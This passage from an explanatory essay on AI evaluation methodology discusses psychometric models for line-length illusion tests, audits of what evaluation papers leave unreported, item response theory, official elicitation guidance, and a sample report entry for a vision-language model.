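P("top") = g/2 + (1 − g) Φ((d + ev + b)/w).

Here d is the percentage by which the top line is longer (negative if the bottom line is longer), and v is 1 if the fins favour the top line, −1 if they favour the bottom line and 0 for the control. Φ is the proportion of a normal curve below a given value. The evaluator estimates four quantities:

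- g, the share of answers that have nothing to do with the picture
- w, how coarse the comparison is
- b, the model's preference for "top" over "bottom"
- e, the effect of the fins, as a percentage of length.

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on control images in some invented cases. At the start, g and b are 0 and w is 5.

| What the framing changes | 2% difference | 5% difference | 20% difference |
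|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 84 | 100 |
| g rises to 0.2 | 62 | 77 | 90 |
| w rises to 10 | 58 | 69 | 98 |
| b rises to 3, top line longer | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| b rises to 3, bottom line longer | 42 | 66 | 100 |

The second and third rows have similar averages, 77% and 75%, but support different conclusions. A rise in g lowers the whole curve, including accuracy on the easiest items, which suggests that the model sometimes misunderstood the question or ignored the picture. A rise in w changes the curve's shape and lowers accuracy most where the lines are close in length, so the framing has probably made the comparison less precise. A change in b shifts the response criterion, which raises accuracy when one line is longer and lowers it when the other is.

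The finned figures add the effect of the illusion. Reversing the fins reverses the sign of ev but leaves b unchanged, so the evaluator can separate the effect of the fins from a habit of answering "top". The 50% differences help to detect recall, because people can see a difference that large despite the illusion. A model that still chooses the side favoured by the fins is probably answering from its knowledge of the figure. If e changes, the evaluator still needs a second task, such as length estimates, to tell whether the change was in what the model registered or in how it answered.

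*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) fits similar curves to LLM judges. Each wording of the judge's prompt has its own sensitivity to quality (roughly w here) and its own thresholds for awarding each mark (roughly b).

The evaluator can estimate the model's capacity by finding the paraphrase with the smallest w on half of the drawings, then measuring w for that paraphrase on the other half. If w is still about 5, the model can compare lines with that precision, even if its average over all 18 paraphrases is 10.

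## What an evaluation report should state

The evaluator has to tell readers which framing produced each score. Most published papers leave out much simpler facts, such as the test date.

### What papers leave out

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited how academic papers describe the AI systems they test. The researchers searched OpenAlex, an index of research publications, and found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched keywords about language models. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law and coding. A DeepSeek language model extracted the details from the abstracts, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers with a readable copy. The researchers checked its output against 231 papers that two people had coded.

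| What the full text disclosed | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, for models that can reason | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because a paper can describe its strategy without printing the prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a smaller audit in which only 49.1% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the exact prompt.

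Many papers also make broader claims than their tests support. About 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) drew conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than the models tested. A reader who sees "language models fail at diagnosis" cannot tell that the evaluator tested a small model with reasoning turned off.

The models were often old as well. On an index of general capability, the best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing. Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same index. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test date, which most papers left out, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap is still 3.83 points if the delay was a year, and it rises to 14.84 if there was no delay. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable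 date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

The audit found no significant difference in how outdated the tested models were between papers with negative conclusions and papers with positive ones, although old models and poor settings might be expected to produce more negative findings. It did not rerun any experiments, so it cannot show which conclusions a newer model or a better prompt would overturn.

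Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. They want journals to reject papers that don't state the exact model version, whether the claim concerns the best available AI or a lesser product, and whether reasoning was on. A companion document instead lists a missing model version or test date as grounds for rejection, and they have not yet reconciled the two. The full checklist includes prompting strategy, tools and the number of runs. None of its headings covers the scoring rule, control images or how much the score varied between prompts, so researchers could complete the checklist without revealing most of the effects of framing.

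### A score as an inference

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that every inference from a score to a capacity relies on a theory of what it means to be capable, which evaluators rarely state. Even a complete list of settings does not explain why the score should count as evidence of the capacity.

Averaging the marks relies on classical test theory, which treats each result as a true score plus random error. Jo and Wilson think this is too simple for AI because wording shifts a model's answers systematically. They add a term for it:

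φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ.

Here φᵢ is the result on item i, θᵢ is the model's true score on that item, s(xᵢ) is the shift caused by the item's wording, and εᵢ is random error. The wording shifts cancel only if they average to zero over the wordings used. Benchmarks usually give each question one wording, and the same people write all the wordings, so the shifts may go in the same direction.

Item response theory, which is common in educational testing, instead estimates an ability from the difficulty of the questions answered correctly. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

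P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where θ is ability and b is difficulty. A model that gets half the questions right has an ability of 1 if their difficulty is 1, and an ability of −1 if their difficulty is −1. Its accuracy is 50% in both cases.

Other theories let evaluators estimate each skill separately. One assumes that a model answers correctly when it has every skill the question needs, apart from occasional slips and lucky guesses. Another adds links between skills, so weakness in one skill can explain weakness in another.

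Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven small open models on eight text tasks, each worded several ways. The first two theories generally ranked the models in the same order but sometimes differed on how well a model had done. One Qwen model was equally accurate at detecting sarcasm and at checking whether a list contained a word from a given category. Its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier.

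The second skill-based theory gave the models much higher social reasoning scores than the first because it allowed poor film recommendations to be explained by a lack of world knowledge as well as by weak social reasoning. Jo and Wilson chose these skills for illustration and do not claim that either theory is correct. The comparison is good evidence that a claim about a skill can depend on the analyst's assumptions, even when the models' answers are the same.

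Such assumptions can also be wrong. In the chart-reading experiment by Wang, Xie and colleagues, InternVL3.5 had passed separate tests of reading and calculation on about three quarters of the questions it got wrong. An evaluator who assumed that the questions required only those two skills would have to count all these errors as slips.

On Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card, evaluators state their assumptions in four fields. The last column shows how they might fill in each field for a line-comparison test.

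| Field | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of capability | What should a higher score mean? | The model can detect smaller differences in length |
| Task structure | Do the items depend on distinct skills? | Finding the lines, comparing them and understanding the question |
| Systematic variation | Which factors does the evaluator average over or hold fixed? | Average over paraphrases, hold reasoning effort fixed |
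| Robustness checks | Would another plausible theory give the same conclusion? | Compare average accuracy with a curve fitted by difficulty |

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) is more descriptive. It mostly collects terms and practices that evaluators already use, including the advice to publish full prompts. It divides an evaluation into seven parts: the target, the task, the system tested, the inputs, the judging of outputs, the measurement and the analysis. Each part is broken down into details. Those for the system include its version, settings, tools and computing budget, and those for judging include who or what marks the answers and with what instructions.

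This framework covers the model and the scoring rule, which the Evaluation Card omits. But an evaluator who used one prompt could fill in all seven parts without considering whether another prompt would give a different score. In the Card's third field, that evaluator would have to state that the prompt stayed fixed. Neither the framework nor the Card requires a separate score for each framing.

### What official bodies ask for

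The most detailed official advice on elicitation among these documents is the July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES, an international network whose members include the United States and the United Kingdom. It treats elicitation as an experiment. Whenever evaluators change a prompt or setting, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also record the settings they rejected.

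NAAIMES calls tuning a prompt on the same items used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets of items: two to five for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. It refers readers to a UK AI Security Institute protocol for the details. These shares are a rule of thumb, and they can be a problem for a small benchmark, because scoring only a quarter of the items doubles the standard error.

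NAAIMES also asks evaluators to report the reasoning effort and to document which company ran the model, because the same model can perform differently on different services. If a model mentions that it is being tested, the evaluator should report this with the results. But the guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it offers little help in deciding what a score shows about a model's capacity.

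It also excludes tests of AI agents, which use tools and work through many steps. For these, it refers evaluators to an example protocol from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and to the draft guidelines that NIST released in January 2026. The NIST guidelines are voluntary and include a section on analysing and reporting results. The comment period closed on 31 March, but NAAIMES still cited the first draft in July.

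The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice helps them comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up the code's chapter on safety and security in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Carro and colleagues call a result internally valid if it is true of the test itself and not caused by flaws in the method, and externally valid if it carries over to other settings.

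The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Those companies can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The underlying duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission is set to begin enforcing them a year later.

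All of this guidance is optional for a researcher who tests someone else's model on visual illusions. The AI Act places legal duties on developers of the models it covers, and they can choose to meet those duties by following the code.

### A report entry

A short table can hold the information requested in these documents, plus the scores under each framing, which they mostly omit. The example below uses Watanabe's results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 with thinking allowed, across all 25 illusions. D is the share of answers naming a side that named the one favoured by the illusion, and 0.5 means no effect.

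| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact model and date | claude-sonnet-5-5, through Anthropic's batch service, October 2026. Thinking allowed at high effort and used in 31% of calls; no tools; temperature (randomness setting) 1 |
| Framings tried | Eight wordings, from a false fact to the stated truth, with three paraphrases of each. One-word answers from a list |
| How they were chosen | To vary what the model was told, not to find the highest score. A pilot of 17,280 calls set the effort levels, because lower ones produced almost no thinking |
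| Elicited performance: physical question | Illusion answers in 0.6% of calls |
| Elicited performance: neutral question about appearance | D = 0.81 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.94) |
| Elicited performance: appearance, after the truth | Illusion answers in 87% of calls; D = 0.85 (0.74 to 0.96) |
| Elicited performance: the other five wordings | Shown in a graph. Only the warning about appearances reduced illusion answers |
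| Framing spread | Not published, because the paper combines the paraphrases |
| Controls | For 11 figures, some control images had a real 10% difference, and the model chose the larger side in 100% of calls with the neutral question. For four other figures, the controls drew the illusion answer at least as often as the illusions did |
| Scoring | A program read the last word. Invalid replies (0.1% across all models and settings) counted as neither correct nor illusion answers. The expected direction of each illusion came from the literature, with no human participants |
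| Claim about capacity | The model can detect a 10% difference in plain drawings of these 11 kinds |
| Grounds for the claim | 1,056 answers about new drawings with known measurements |
| Not established | Whether the model sees the illusions or knows what people report, and whether it can detect a real difference when the illusion is also present |

A typical summary would reduce all this to one number, either 0.6% or 87%, and leave out the question that produced it.

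The entry also shows that the study, though well documented, does not report framing spread. That spread should be measured across the three paraphrases of each question. The difference between 0.6% and 87% does not count, because the two questions pose different problems. Watanabe released every response, so anyone could calculate the spread, although three paraphrases would give only a rough estimate.

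An evaluation report also has to list the framings that failed. If evaluators claim that a model cannot do something, readers need to know which other reasonable conditions they tried.

### Cost, leaked items and long reports

Writing down the settings takes very little effort. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the three essential items on their checklist would take about two sentences. Testing more framings need not take much more work, since the evaluator can use fewer test items under each one. An evaluator who can test only one framing can write "framing spread: not measured" to warn the reader.

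Using the strongest models can also be expensive, and Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders pay for access. NAAIMES advises a small trial run before the full test, but treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

Some developers need only a quick score to see whether a recent change helped. Jo and Wilson accept this use of benchmarks, but point out that it still involves assumptions about which differences matter. Those assumptions become more important when someone later cites the score as evidence of scientific progress or safety.

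A more serious objection is that published questions could end up in a model's training data, and a later model may then recall the answers. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. Evaluators can still publish the instructions, the scoring rule and a few sample items that they will not use again. Keeping items private does not remove the risk completely, because the evaluator has to send them to the company that runs the model, and companies differ in what data they keep.

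NIST has adopted a version of this approach for images. Its voluntary AI Technology Evaluation programme tests models on blind data, starting with vision-language models and image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026). The aim is to keep models from seeing the test data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders cannot inspect the items for mistakes, so they have to trust whoever runs the test.

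Another solution is to generate the test images with a program. Watanabe published the code for the 25 illusions, and changing its random seed or settings produces new images. An evaluator can publish the old images and test the next model on new ones. This protects against recall of particular pictures, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of drawings from the same program. The score might reflect practice on that kind of drawing more than a general ability to compare lines.

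Most readers will not get past the abstract, so it has to include the essential conditions. An abstract for Watanabe's result could read, "Claude Sonnet 5.5 was tested in October 2026 on 25 classic illusion figures, with high-effort thinking and no tools. It gave the illusion answer in 0.6% of calls when asked for the physical fact, and in 87% when told that fact and asked how the figure looked. It detected 10% differences in plain drawings, but the test did not include illusion figures with real differences."

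That takes fewer than 400 characters. The table can follow in the main text so readers can compare models, and the prompts and individual answers can go in a separate file so they can check the scoring or calculate the missing spread.
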